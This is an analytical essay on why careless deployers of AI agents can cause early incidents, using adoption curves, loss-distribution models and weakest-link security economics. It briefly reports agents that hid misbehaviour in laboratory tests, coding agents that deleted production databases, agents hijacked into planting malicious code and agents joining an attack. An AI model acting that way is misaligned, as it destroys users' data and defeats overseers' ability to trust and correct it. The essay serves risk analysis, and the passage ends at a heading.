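An established firm has strong incentives to be careful. A bank whose agent sends money to the wrong accounts must repay its customers and explain itself to regulators. A startup with six months of cash left may be less careful, because it will close anyway if it doesn't grow, and it can't lose more than it has. If its agent leaks customers' medical records, much of the harm falls on the customers. A hobbyist isn't running a business, so the prediction about what makes business sense doesn't apply. Markets can put a careless company out of business, but usually only after the accident.

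*Lab vs. Life* suggests that competition could increase the risk. Nimble startups, or firms that ignore rules as Uber ignored taxi laws, might beat more cautious rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor call this an arms race, in which competitors deploy increasingly powerful AI without adequate oversight. They accept that such races are common in the history of industry. They say companies could push the costs of poor safety onto other people, and the races ended when regulators made the companies bear those costs. They cite self-driving cars as an industry in which the more careful company did better.

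This is a reasonable account of how carelessness ends, but it allows for considerable harm first. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) summarizes what Narayanan and Kapoor consider normal. His summary includes an early period of "safety chaos" before regulators catch up, as they did in American meatpacking and coal mining. On that reading, a normal technology can still hurt many people before most firms have worked out how to use it.

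Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that countries have little reason to compete by being less careful, since accidents mostly harm the country that allows them. They compare AI with nuclear power, where local fears produced a local backlash. The comparison fits an agent that runs a factory, but it fits less well when an agent sends messages or changes files over the internet, because the people it harms may live anywhere.

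### Why attackers need not wait for firms

In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor separated their arguments more clearly in a reply to Thompson, who had agreed that the economic evidence so far looked normal but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In the essay, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that their argument about jobs rests on how quickly AI spreads, while their argument about misuse rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

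Narayanan and Kapoor then grant that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of adoption that organisations face. A criminal needs no training programme, legal review or new factory layout. The AI as Normal Technology guide had already said that the economic and safety arguments were largely different and that a reader could accept one without the other. Anyone who infers from slow adoption that misuse will come late is therefore using an argument that Narayanan and Kapoor don't make.

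They are hopeful because defenders can use the same tools. Programs that automatically find software flaws have outperformed human researchers for years. Although anyone could download them, they became core defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. But the authors concede that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk this time.

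Slow adoption may put defenders at a disadvantage, because most of them are organisations and face the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A hospital that takes five years to approve an AI tool for its doctors may take just as long to approve one that searches its network for weaknesses, while its attackers can use new tools at once. So the slowness that delays job losses could also leave some targets exposed for longer. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to encourage defenders to adopt AI, which suggests that they see this danger.

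### Where careless deployers fit

Careless deployers, like attackers, don't wait for slow organisational adoption. A founder can run an agent overnight without a committee's approval, and an employee can bypass the committee by connecting an agent to the payment system without telling anyone. The labour-market argument therefore gives little reason to think that their accidents will come late.

The misuse argument doesn't fit permissive deployers well, however, because they are not trying to do damage. If an agent deletes files by accident, a backup it can't delete may be enough to limit the loss to a morning's work, whereas an attacker would look for a way around the backup. Accidents are therefore easier to guard against than attacks, provided someone has put the safeguard in place.

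On the other hand, the careless deployer's agent already has access to the company's systems. The founder has given it the password to the customer database, which a thief would have to steal, so security measures meant to keep strangers out will treat it as a legitimate user. Some defences work regardless of intent, such as email filters that block suspicious messages, but many of the protections that give defenders their advantage against outsiders will not help.

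Outsiders who hijack agents don't have to wait for slow adopters either, but they do need victims. The number of potential victims depends on how many permissive deployers there are, much more than on what the median firm does.

So only Narayanan and Kapoor's third argument, about incentives and control, applies to accidents, and this is the part of their view that has changed most. In September 2025 they wrote that controlling AI without first aligning it with human values "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A year later they described controlling AI agents as an important but unsolved problem, and called for research, usable tools and organisational changes to make companies adopt them. They remain cautiously optimistic, but their optimism now depends on investments that have yet to happen, and it puts no limit on how soon a careless deployer could have its first serious accident.

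### What slow adoption does delay

Slow adoption still prevents a great deal of harm. A firm without agents can't have an accident with one, and most firms have few or no agents. When they adopt them, many will start with a few limited tasks. Both facts keep down the total number of errors and can delay the point when expected yearly harm becomes large.

Some harms, such as mass job losses, can't happen without wide use. Narayanan and Kapoor also imagine an agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. A startup whose product had only a few hundred customers could not cause that accident. Failures that spread because thousands of firms rely on a single model also can't happen until that many firms rely on it.

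Slow adoption also gives people time to react. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, regulators introduced curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause trading. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that regulation would be harder if adoption were too fast for regulators to intervene in time. They had seen no adoption that fast in consequential tasks, even where there was no regulation to slow it, and they recommend tracking the rate of adoption.

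Kapoor and Narayanan think the 2026 laboratory incidents support this more patient view. The public learned of the misbehaviour, and reacted fiercely, while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. Small failures may therefore warn society before large ones happen, but this order is not guaranteed. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that "it could only take one case", and the size of an agent's first failure depends partly on how much access its deployer has granted.

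The average adoption rate is also the wrong measure of this risk. Suppose the share of firms using AI stays at one-fifth for two years while the number of people running an unsupervised agent with full access to their employer's systems rises from ten thousand to a hundred thousand. Surveys would show no growth in adoption, but the chance of a serious accident might be several times higher.

All of this assumes that the technology keeps developing roughly as it has. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds unless there is a future discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The AI Futures Project expects recursive self-improvement to cause such a discontinuity, and expects AI laboratories to be among the first to use the results. If the group is right, the time that slow adoption provides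 could run out while most firms are still in the early stages of diffusion.

Even without such a break, people need time to learn how to use a new tool safely, which Narayanan and Kapoor give as one reason adoption is slow. A cautious firm can let others do some of that learning first. Earlier deployers have to learn from their own accidents, some of which will affect other people's data.

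## The arithmetic of first incidents and total harm

A careless minority can bring the first incident forward by years and still cause very little of the total damage. A small model illustrates this with made-up numbers, because nobody has the data to replace them. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that insurers do not yet have histories of settled claims for damage by agents.

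### Two groups of deployers

Suppose 100,000 people and organisations will eventually use agents. Of these, 1,000 are permissive, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an incident in any month. The other 99,000 are cautious, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Adding these chances gives an expected 1 incident a month from the permissive group and 0.99 from the cautious group. So 1% of the deployers cause about half of the expected incidents.

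Now suppose that only the permissive group has started. One permissive deployer has a 99.9% chance of getting through the first month without an incident. The chance that all 1,000 do is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. So the chance of at least one incident in the first month is about 63%, before any cautious firm has switched on an agent.

The 1,000 careless deployers are together about as accident-prone as the 99,000 careful ones, so they have the first incident only because they start earlier. If both groups had started on the same day, the careful group would have been almost as likely to have it.

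The permissive minority determines when the first incident happens, but the cautious majority can account for most of the total loss if its incidents cost more. A bank or a hospital has more to lose than a hobbyist. If an incident costs a permissive deployer $50,000 and a cautious firm $5 million, the permissive group's expected loss is $50,000 a month and the cautious group's is $4.95 million, or 99% of the total.

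That 99% depends heavily on the costs chosen. In the model, cautious firms have incidents a hundredth as often as permissive deployers but lose a hundred times as much in each one, so every deployer has the same expected loss of $50 a month. If an incident at a permissive deployer also cost $5 million, the permissive group would cause half of the total loss. It could easily cost that much once harm to outsiders is counted, as with the startup that leaks medical records.

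### How long the head start lasts

Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as few non-adopters remain. In the logistic curve, a common version, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows at a constant rate, r. That ratio is 1 to 99 at 1% adoption and 1 to 1 at 50%, so it has to grow 99-fold, which takes ln(99)/r, or about 4.6/r, years. If r is 0.5 a year, the median firm adopts about nine years after the first 1%.

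Estimates of r vary a lot. Anthropic (2025) cites Census Bureau figures in which AI use among American firms rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in early August 2025, which gives an r of slightly more than 0.5 a year. Later figures are hard to compare with these because the Bureau changed its question that November. According to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), the last survey with the old wording found only 10%. Under the new wording, the rise from 18% to 19.8% by early May suggests an r of about 0.3 and a wait of some 15 years, though this estimate rests on only a few months of data.

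All these figures are for AI in general. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), which projects the effect of agents on jobs, fits a rate of 0.25 to a survey of enterprises, but the fit is poor. It assumes a rate of 0.85 for agents in the San Francisco Bay Area, the fastest of the paper's five regions. The wait would be about 18 years at the lower rate and just over five at the higher one. The formula also assumes that every firm eventually adopts. If fewer than half of firms ever use agents, the median firm never adopts.

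Nine years is also longer than the gap between the two groups' first incidents, because some cautious firms adopt well before the median one. Suppose the 1,000 permissive deployers are the first 1% to adopt and all later deployers are cautious. With r at 0.5, the expected number of incidents among cautious deployers reaches one after about four years, when around 7% of deployers have adopted. By then, the expected number among permissive deployers is about 48.

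After about 17 months, there are as many cautious deployers as permissive ones. From then on, the cautious group has the larger expected loss, although its first incident is probably still years away. The incident record at the end of year three would therefore be a poor guide to where most of the expected loss lies. It would probably contain only small accidents at permissive deployers, so a reader might reasonably conclude that cautious firms were not much of a problem.

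### Whether the first adopters are the careless ones

The head start depends on the assumption that the most permissive deployers are also the earliest. The standard classification of adopters comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers. Rogers (1983), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, assumes that adoption dates follow a bell curve and divides it by standard deviations from the average date:

| Category | Share of adopters |
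|---|---|
| Innovators | first 2.5% |
| Early adopters | next 13.5% |
| Early majority | next 34% |
| Late majority | next 34% |
| Laggards | last 16% |

The median adopter falls on the boundary between the early and late majority. On the logistic curve with r = 0.5, the last innovator adopts about seven years before the median adopter.

Rogers sorts people into categories only by when they adopt. He describes innovators as venturesome people who like risk and accept that some of their new ideas will fail, which seems to fit a founder who gives an agent the production password. But he calls these descriptions "ideal types", to which there are always exceptions. He also found that earlier adopters tend to be richer and better educated, to run larger operations and to cope better with uncertainty. They need money to absorb the failures. A bank with a large security team could be an innovator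 in this sense, and the Census Bureau's finding that large firms use AI more fits that pattern.

Rogers discusses one theory that is closer to the picture of the reckless startup. The anthropologist Frank Cancian proposed that while an innovation is still uncertain, people of lower-middle status adopt it faster than people of upper-middle status because they have less to lose. The evidence is mixed, with the pattern appearing in 23 of 49 data sets on farmers.

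The model's results depend heavily on its assumption about who adopts first. Suppose instead that permissive deployers make up 1% of every wave of adoption. At 1% adoption, there are only 10 of them alongside 990 cautious firms. The expected number of incidents reaches one after about 27 months instead of one month, and the two groups are about equally likely to have the first one. Establishing the size of the head start therefore requires data on who adopts agents first, as well as on how fast they spread.

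### The worst of many incidents

So far we have assumed that every incident in a group costs the same amount, and that a permissive deployer's incident never costs more than $50,000. Under those assumptions, the permissive group has the first incident but can never cause the first serious harm. Real losses vary, and the largest loss grows as incidents accumulate. If the chance of an incident per deployer is constant, the largest loss therefore also grows with the number of deployers. How fast it grows depends on how much rarer losses become as they get larger.

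Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* estimates the worst of n incidents as the loss that only one incident in n should exceed. If costs follow an exponential distribution, the chance of exceeding a given loss shrinks by the same factor with each extra dollar, and the worst of n incidents costs roughly the average multiplied by the natural logarithm of n. With an average of $50,000, the worst of 100 incidents costs about $230,000, and the worst of 10,000 costs only about twice that, $460,000. *Theory of Financial Risk* gives the same result and notes how slow this growth is.

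In a Pareto distribution with a given minimum loss and exponent α, the chance that a loss exceeds x is (minimum/x) to the power α. Large losses are more common when α is smaller. The worst of n incidents is roughly the minimum multiplied by n to the power 1/α. Newman defines the exponent differently, so his formula looks slightly different. With a minimum of $10,000 and α at 1.25, the average cost is again $50,000. The worst of 100 incidents costs about $400,000, and the worst of 10,000 costs about $16 million, forty times as much.

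These are typical values, and the worst case can be quite different. *Weak Convergence (IA). Sequences of Random Vectors* (2016) derives the exact limits. In the exponential case, the dollar gap between the worst loss and the estimate stays about the same however many incidents there are. In the Pareto case, the worst loss differs from the estimate by a multiple, so the dollar gap grows with the estimate. With α at 1.25, the worst of 10,000 incidents has about a 1 in 18 chance of costing more than $160 million.

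The table applies these formulas to the permissive group, with one incident a month. If serious harm means a loss above $1 million, the last column shows how long it takes for the expected number of such losses to reach one.

| How costs vary | Median incident | Worst of 100 | Worst of 10,000 | Wait for a loss above $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, average $50,000 | $35,000 | $230,000 | $460,000 | 40 million years |
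| Pareto, α = 1.25 | $17,000 | $400,000 | $16 million | 26 years |
| Pareto, α = 0.7 | $27,000 | $7.2 million | $5.2 billion | 2 years |

The median incident is much the same in all three rows, so the first few dozen small accidents would be little help in telling which row was right. But the rows differ on who is likely to cause the first serious harm. The cautious firms' first $5 million incident is expected after about four years. If α is 0.7, the permissive group will probably have caused a serious loss by then. If α is 1.25, the chance of that is only about one in seven, so the cautious firms are likely to be first. In the exponential case, the cautious firms are practically certain to be first.

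Evidence from related fields favours the bottom row. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, cite studies that estimate α for cyber losses at between 0.6 and 0.7. They also cite a study of losses from failures in banks' operations, in which α was below 1 in six of eight business lines. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found similarly extreme distributions in nearly every business sector for cyber losses from 2008 to 2020. Cyber losses include those from deliberate attacks, though, and losses from an agent's accidents may be less extreme.

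An α of 1 or less also undermines the earlier claim that cautious firms cause 99% of expected loss, because a Pareto distribution with such an α has an infinite mean. Any actual set of losses has a finite average, but as Newman explains, one huge loss can change it completely, so it is a poor guide to the next set. No real deployer can lose an infinite amount, and capping losses makes the mean finite but dependent on the cap. With α at 0.7, the mean is about $240,000 if no incident can cost more than $10 million, and about $1 million if the cap is $1 billion. The cap for a permissive deployer depends on what its agent can reach.

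*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring agents, argues that the worst AI incidents are becoming more severe. Its examples run from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to a 2025 lawsuit over false claims by Google's AI search, which allegedly cost a solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Some of this increase would happen even if AI became no more dangerous, because the expected worst case grows with the number of incidents. If that number doubled every year for three years, the expected worst would grow about fivefold with α at 1.25 and about twentyfold with α at 0.7. The increase in the report's examples looks much larger, but a few well-known cases are not a representative sample.

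### When deployers' accidents are connected

The 63% chance of an incident in the first month assumes that deployers fail independently. Suppose instead that all 1,000 permissive deployers run the same model and fail only when it does, which happens in one month out of 1,000. The expected number of incidents is still one a month, because each failure hits all 1,000 deployers at once. But the chance of any incident in the first month falls to 0.1%, so a long period without incidents would be weak evidence of safety.

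Real deployers are somewhere between these extremes. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, so a flaw in one company's model could affect a large share of users. They also give reasons why deployers are less closely linked than that number suggests. Each company offers several models that fail in different ways, most developers keep another company's model as a backup, and the model companies fix flaws quickly.

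Xu and colleagues show why adding more deployers doesn't average this risk away. In their formula, losses are usually independent, but with probability q a shared failure, such as a bad model update, affects everyone. However many deployers there are, the variance of the average loss is at least q(1 − q) times the squared difference between the average loss during a shared failure and the average loss at other times. Suppose a shared failure happens one month in 100 and raises the average loss per deployer from $50 to $50,000. The standard deviation is then about $5,000 per deployer, roughly nine times the average monthly loss, whether a thousand deployers share the risk or a million.

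### When deployers change their behaviour

The model also gives each deployer a fixed chance of an incident, but deployers often change their agents and safeguards. Trout and colleagues expect a customer's risk to shift materially between buying an insurance policy and renewing it. They also report, from anecdotal data, that use of AI tends to jump when a company moves from a pilot to everyday work. A firm might then have many more incidents because its agent does more, even if the firm is just as careful as before.

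Small changes among cautious firms can affect total incidents more than large changes among permissive ones. If 1% of cautious firms relaxed to the permissive standard, the number of permissive deployers would almost double, and total incidents would rise from about two a month to three.

Some evidence suggests that AI is going wrong less often per use. In an analysis by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company that Trout and colleagues present, an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of usage grew about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years. The report acknowledges that the analysis has only three yearly data points, relies mostly on consumer use, and mixes actual harm with attempts at misuse that companies blocked. Even if the fall is real, the number of incidents still quadrupled, and that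 number determines when the first incident happens and how bad the worst one is.

### When a new model changes the risk

Permissiveness may be harmless until agents are capable of a particular kind of damage. An agent that can't find a way into another company's systems won't break into them, however little supervision it has. For harms like this, the date of the first incident depends mostly on when a capable enough model comes out, and adopting agents before then makes no difference. If that model arrives only when half of all deployers have adopted agents, the expected number of incidents is 1 a month for the permissive group and 0.49 for the cautious group. The permissive group still has about a two-thirds chance of having the first incident, but its lead is only weeks.

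Some thresholds have already been crossed. Xu and colleagues list coding agents that deleted production databases in 2025 and 2026. Trout and colleagues point to a more recent example, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April 2026 and which could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Anthropic restricted access at first to let defenders fix their systems, so ordinary hobbyists and startups could not be the first to use it.

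A new model can also raise every deployer's risk at once. Suppose that two years after the permissive group starts, a release makes every deployer ten times as likely to have an incident. Each group's share of incidents stays the same, but the cautious firms' first incident is now expected about four months after the release instead of two years. A forecast based only on adoption would miss this, because it can happen without any change in the number of firms using agents.

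The result is different if the release adds a new danger that supervision can't catch. Suppose it gives every deployer an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of an incident each month. At full adoption, this adds 0.1 incidents a month among permissive firms and 9.9 among cautious ones. A cautious firm would then probably have the first incident of the new kind, because there are more cautious firms.

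## When the least careful deployer sets everyone's security

A deployer's risk often depends on other people's care as well as its own, though the model above included only its own. Even if a hospital watches its own agents closely, a contractor's agent may leak its patients' records.

The claim that the least careful deployer sets everyone's security is stronger than the arithmetic of first incidents, which applies even to deployers who have nothing to do with one another. In a weakest-link problem, careful deployers also can't protect themselves from the careless one, however much they spend. Decades before AI agents existed, economists worked out when this happens.

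### Three ways that effort combines

A public good is something that everyone can use and that one person's use does not diminish, such as a flood wall. Economists traditionally assumed that people's contributions to a public good simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. If xᵢ is the effort of party i and X is the protection everyone gets, the three rules are:

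- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Total effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), the computer scientists Anderson and Moore use a medieval city to illustrate how security can depend on different people's efforts. If each family guards one stretch of the wall during a siege, the laziest family determines whether the city falls. In a war of attrition, everyone's effort counts. If two champions fight to settle the dispute, only the city's best knight matters.

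More than one rule can apply to the same data. Suppose five companies hold copies of the same medical records. A careless agent at any one of them can expose the records, so secrecy depends on the least careful company. But if that agent deletes its company's copy, the records survive as long as any company has a good backup, so survival depends on the most careful one.

### How much each party will spend

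In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian worked out how much effort people choose when each considers only their own interests. Party i gains vᵢ if the shared system works and gives up cᵢ for each unit of effort. Its expected payoff is P(X)·vᵢ − cᵢ·xᵢ, where P(X) is the chance that the system works and xᵢ is the party's effort. It adds effort until another unit would lower that payoff.

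Suppose a bank and a startup share a customer database. A breach would cost the bank $1 million and the startup $100,000. A unit of effort costs either of them $10,000. The chance of a breach is e^(−X), where X is the level of protection, so a breach is certain with no protection and each unit cuts the chance by about 63%.

If one party alone controlled X, it would stop adding to X when v·e^(−X) = c, at which point the chance of a breach has fallen to c/v. The bank's ratio of benefit to cost, v/c, is 100, so it would stop at a 1% chance of a breach, which takes 4.6 units and costs $46,000. The startup's ratio is 10, so it would stop at 10%, which takes 2.3 units and costs $23,000.

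Under the weakest-link rule, the party with the lowest ratio sets the outcome. Here that is the startup, which stops at 2.3 units. The bank would like 4.6, but anything it does beyond 2.3 is wasted while the startup stays there, so the bank stops at 2.3 too.

Under the total-effort rule, the bank wants 4.6 units in all, regardless of who provides them, and the startup wants only 2.3. If each provided 2.3, the total would be more than the startup wanted, so it would cut back and the bank would make up the difference. This continues until the bank provides everything. Under the best-shot rule, the bank also provides all 4.6 units, because a smaller effort by the startup would add nothing. In both cases, the party with the highest ratio determines the outcome.

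| Rule | Bank spends | Startup spends | Chance of a breach | Best chance for both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | $23,000 | $23,000 | 10% | 1.8% |
| Total effort | $46,000 | nothing | 1% | 0.9% |
| Best shot | $46,000 | nothing | 1% | 0.9% |

The last column shows the chance of a breach at which the two parties' combined spending and losses would be lowest. Under the weakest-link rule, the actual chance is far from that level. The bank has also halved its own spending, so an inspector would find it no more careful than the startup, even though the bank has ten times as much at stake.

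Without cooperating, the two parties can expect 10% at best. Any equal level of effort between zero and 2.3 units is stable, because neither party gains by doing more than the other. Varian thinks the highest level is the likely one, since both prefer it. He also shows that it is the only outcome if one party moves first and the other can see what it did.

According to Varian, adding parties makes a weakest-link system less reliable because a larger group is more likely to include somebody for whom the effort is very difficult. A founder with no staff to watch an agent overnight is one example.

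Hirshleifer's own conclusion sounds more optimistic. He found that people fall less far short of the ideal under the weakest-link rule than under the total-effort rule, because nobody can slack without lowering their own protection. Experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) supported the prediction that people free-ride least under the weakest-link rule.

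But this good news depends on the parties being similar. Two identical banks sharing the database would each choose 4.6 units under the weakest-link rule, which is also the best level for them jointly. The example goes wrong because it pairs a bank with a startup, and tail deployers are by definition unlike most other deployers. Hirshleifer also thought the rule helped explain why people behave unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty, but a hobbyist who leaves an agent running overnight has little reason to think anyone depends on him.

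The bank could pay the startup to be more careful. Reaching the joint optimum would cost each of them another $17,000 and save the bank about $82,000 in expected losses, so the bank could pay both amounts and still gain. Large firms can make this arrangement with suppliers they know, but not with thousands of strangers.

The weakest-link formula also ignores the number of careful parties, which matters when accidents are independent. Suppose 100 deployers can each expose a shared system. One has a 10% chance of doing so in a year, and the other 99 have a 0.1% chance each. The risk is 10% by the formula, but the actual chance of at least one accident is about 18%. With 1,000 careful deployers, the chance is 67%, and the careful deployers account for most of it. So the least careful deployer sets everyone's security only if the careful ones are few or extremely careful.

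### Who suffers from a breach

Varian's startup at least loses $100,000 when the database leaks, but many deployers lose much less than the damage they cause. Anderson and Moore argue that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does, and that systems are especially likely to fail when the person guarding them is not the one harmed by a failure.

Their best example comes from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a transaction, the bank had to refund the money unless it could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually insist that their machines were secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, even though this arrangement should have saved them money. Their staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously, so they became careless.

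Anderson and Moore also repeat Varian's observation that someone might pay $20 for antivirus software to stop a virus from wiping their own disk, but not to stop it from using their computer to attack Microsoft's website. A hobbyist may likewise spend an evening making sure that an agent can't delete his photographs, but no time checking whether it can send junk mail to strangers.

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI, α, and how much to spend on security, d. The chance of a breach is α/(α + d), and the damage grows with the level of deployment, the capability of the AI and the severity of a breach, λ. When the firm chooses d to minimise its own costs, the chance of a breach is proportional to 1/√λ. A firm that bears only a quarter of the damage therefore accepts twice the chance of a breach that it would if it bore all of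 it, and a firm that bears a hundredth accepts ten times the chance. Both also deploy AI more widely than they would if they bore all the damage.

Choi's main result is that better AI can lead a firm to use less of it, if breaches would be very damaging and the better AI needs wider access to be useful. In the same formula, a firm with little to lose uses more AI as it improves. A more capable model could therefore widen the gap between firms, with hospitals using less AI while startups give it more passwords. The effect disappears if firms can limit an agent's access to what each task requires.

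Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74% of organisations gave agents more privileges than necessary and only 22% applied access controls consistently. If these figures are right, excessive access is common, not limited to a few careless firms, and the least secure firm in a shared system may be quite an ordinary one.

### The unilateralist's curse

One careless actor can also cause harm when there is no shared system. If each of N people independently has probability p of taking a harmful step, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 1%, that chance is 63% for 100 people and 99% for 500. This is the same calculation as for the first month's incidents among permissive deployers.

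Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the formula to explain how well-meaning people can produce this result. Each person judges whether an action would be good for everyone, and each judgement contains some random error. If anyone can act alone, the most optimistic person decides, even when the group's average judgement is correct. In one of their cases, four people each have about a 16% chance of mistaking a bad idea for a good one, so the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is about 50%. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859, one landowner released some because he thought a few rabbits could do little harm, and they went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

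This model fits the most permissive deployers only loosely. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone cares only about the common good, but a founder deciding whether to give an agent the production password is mostly thinking about the company, so self-interest adds to any errors of judgement. Those errors may not be independent either, since many deployers copy their settings from the same online guides. And the 63% figure applies to serious harm only if all 100 people are able to cause it.

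Under their remedy, the "principle of conformity", people in this position would hold back, for example by acting only if they think a majority of those who could act would approve. To follow it, they have to recognise the position they are in, and few people who leave an agent running overnight think they are deciding for everyone.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their principle, because progress has often come from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its reply on that concession. Permissive deployers may well do some good too, by finding out what agents can do. But this argument is about whether unilateral action does more good than harm, and someone could accept that it does and still expect permissive deployers to cause an early accident.

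*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes an extreme version of this claim, that a single person who releases a capable agent without safeguards is enough to cause a loss of control. It also calls early demonstrations such as ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody had instructed to cause harm, "impotent". Plenty of people were willing to release a dangerous agent, but the agent couldn't do much.

### Where one deployer can expose everyone

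Few papers since 2025 have applied these models to AI agents. Most of those are theoretical, and some aren't about deployers. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) uses game theory to analyse the Hugging Face incident, but the players are the AI agents that joined the attack. The paper looks for rules under which an attack would not be a stable outcome, whatever the agents are like. Such rules could help a laboratory design a safer evaluation, but the paper doesn't show how one deployer's carelessness affects another.

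The weakest-link rule fits best when many agents have access to the same system. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) surveys Colonel Blotto games, in which two sides divide limited resources among several battlefields. In one version, the defender has to hold every battlefield and the attacker needs to win only one. If both sides have equal resources, the defender succeeds half the time with one battlefield and only 5% of the time with ten. To get back to half with ten battlefields, the defender needs ten times the attacker's resources. An employee who connects an unapproved agent to the payment system gives the company another battlefield to defend. These figures assume that every battlefield is equally exposed, so a company that keeps most agents away from its payments will do better.

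Software packages can spread the damage much further. Anderson and Moore note that a program's correctness can depend on its most careless programmer. Suppose that one maintainer of a popular package lets an agent publish updates without review, and someone tricks the agent into adding malicious code. The update exposes every company that installs it, including typical firms that are cautious about agents and companies that have never used one.

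A client's data is also only as secure as the least careful firm that holds it. A hospital that sends records to five contractors may not know which one that is. The patients know even less, and have no say in how any of the contractors supervises its agents.

Who can raise the lowest level of care depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. When one organisation runs every agent, it can impose a minimum standard by itself. When several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, none of them controls the whole, and their incentives may conflict. On the open internet there is no central authority, and some failures cannot be addressed by any one organisation's controls. Reid and colleagues exclude cases in which a person breaks the agreed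 rules, so their analysis of shared platforms leaves out some of the least careful and most troublesome deployers.

Careful parties may also respond to one another in ways that weaken security. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adapts a model by the economists Kunreuther and Heal, in which one party's weak protection raises its neighbours' risk and the parties together spend too little on protection. Anderson and Moore describe the airline version, in which an airline may not screen bags transferred from a carrier it believes is careful. A bank might likewise accept files from a partner's agent without checking them because the partner has a good reputation. If the partner has since switched its agent to auto-approve, the bank may not find out until something goes wrong.

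### Where carelessness stays contained

The weakest-link rule does not apply when an accident harms only the deployer. The agent that deleted the inbox of Meta's director of AI safety did not affect anyone else's email. Even if a thousand such accidents happened, each deployer would bear its own loss, and nobody else would need to spend anything to avoid them.

The least careful deployer does not set everyone's security when potential victims can protect themselves. If a careless deployer's agent sends a fraudulent invoice, the recipient loses money only by paying it. As under the best-shot rule, the loss is prevented if either side is careful, so a bank that checks its invoices is safe from this fraud no matter how many startups neglect their agents.

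Victims can also limit some damage after an incident. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who chooses its protection first and an attacker who responds. It finds that handling break-ins better can improve security even if they are just as frequent. A bank can't stop a supplier's agent from leaking a password, but it can cancel the password within minutes. A fast response is much less useful once an agent has published medical records, because nobody can make the people who read them forget what they learned.

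In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), attackers choose the target with the highest expected value, which isn't necessarily the weakest. An attack on a hobbyist with a 50% chance of yielding $2,000 is worth $1,000 on average. An attack on a bank with a 1% chance of yielding $5 million is worth $50,000, so a rational attacker chooses the bank. But if the hobbyist works at the bank and his agent has the bank's passwords, he may be the most valuable target. The paper also argues that when one defender improves its security, attackers turn to others, so a bank's spending on security can make a less careful firm a more attractive target. This reasoning doesn't apply to accidents, because nobody chooses where they happen.

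Some kinds of protection follow the total-effort rule. *The Adversarial Discount* gives the example of organisations pooling signs of an attack, and predicts that they will share too little because everyone benefits whether or not they contribute. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) similarly explain that companies underinvest in AI safety because each pays for its own precautions but can't capture all the benefits. This explanation is persuasive for safety research, where one generous laboratory can help everyone, but less so for a shared database, where the bank's precautions can't make up for the startup's carelessness.

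Another category, "mutual restraint", may describe the most permissive deployers better. In its classification of global public goods, the research group AI Impacts (2016) put nuclear non-proliferation in this category because countries provide it by refraining from doing something. Other people likewise need a permissive deployer to refrain from handing over a password, and refraining may take no money or expertise.

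A careful firm can defend itself against an outside agent only if it knows the agent can reach its systems. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey that Choi cites, 79% of organisations said agents were creating access routes hard to monitor.

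## Which risks grow with total adoption and which need one careless deployer

One careless startup using AI agents can leak a hospital's records, but putting a million people out of work would take thousands of deployers. Slow adoption by typical firms therefore delays harms that depend on widespread use much more than harms that a single deployer can cause.

The risks can be sorted by how many deployers it takes to cause each one. If one is enough, the harm can begin as soon as a careless deployer has an agent capable of it. If it takes half the firms in an industry, when the harm begins depends heavily on the median adopter.

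### Risks that grow with adoption

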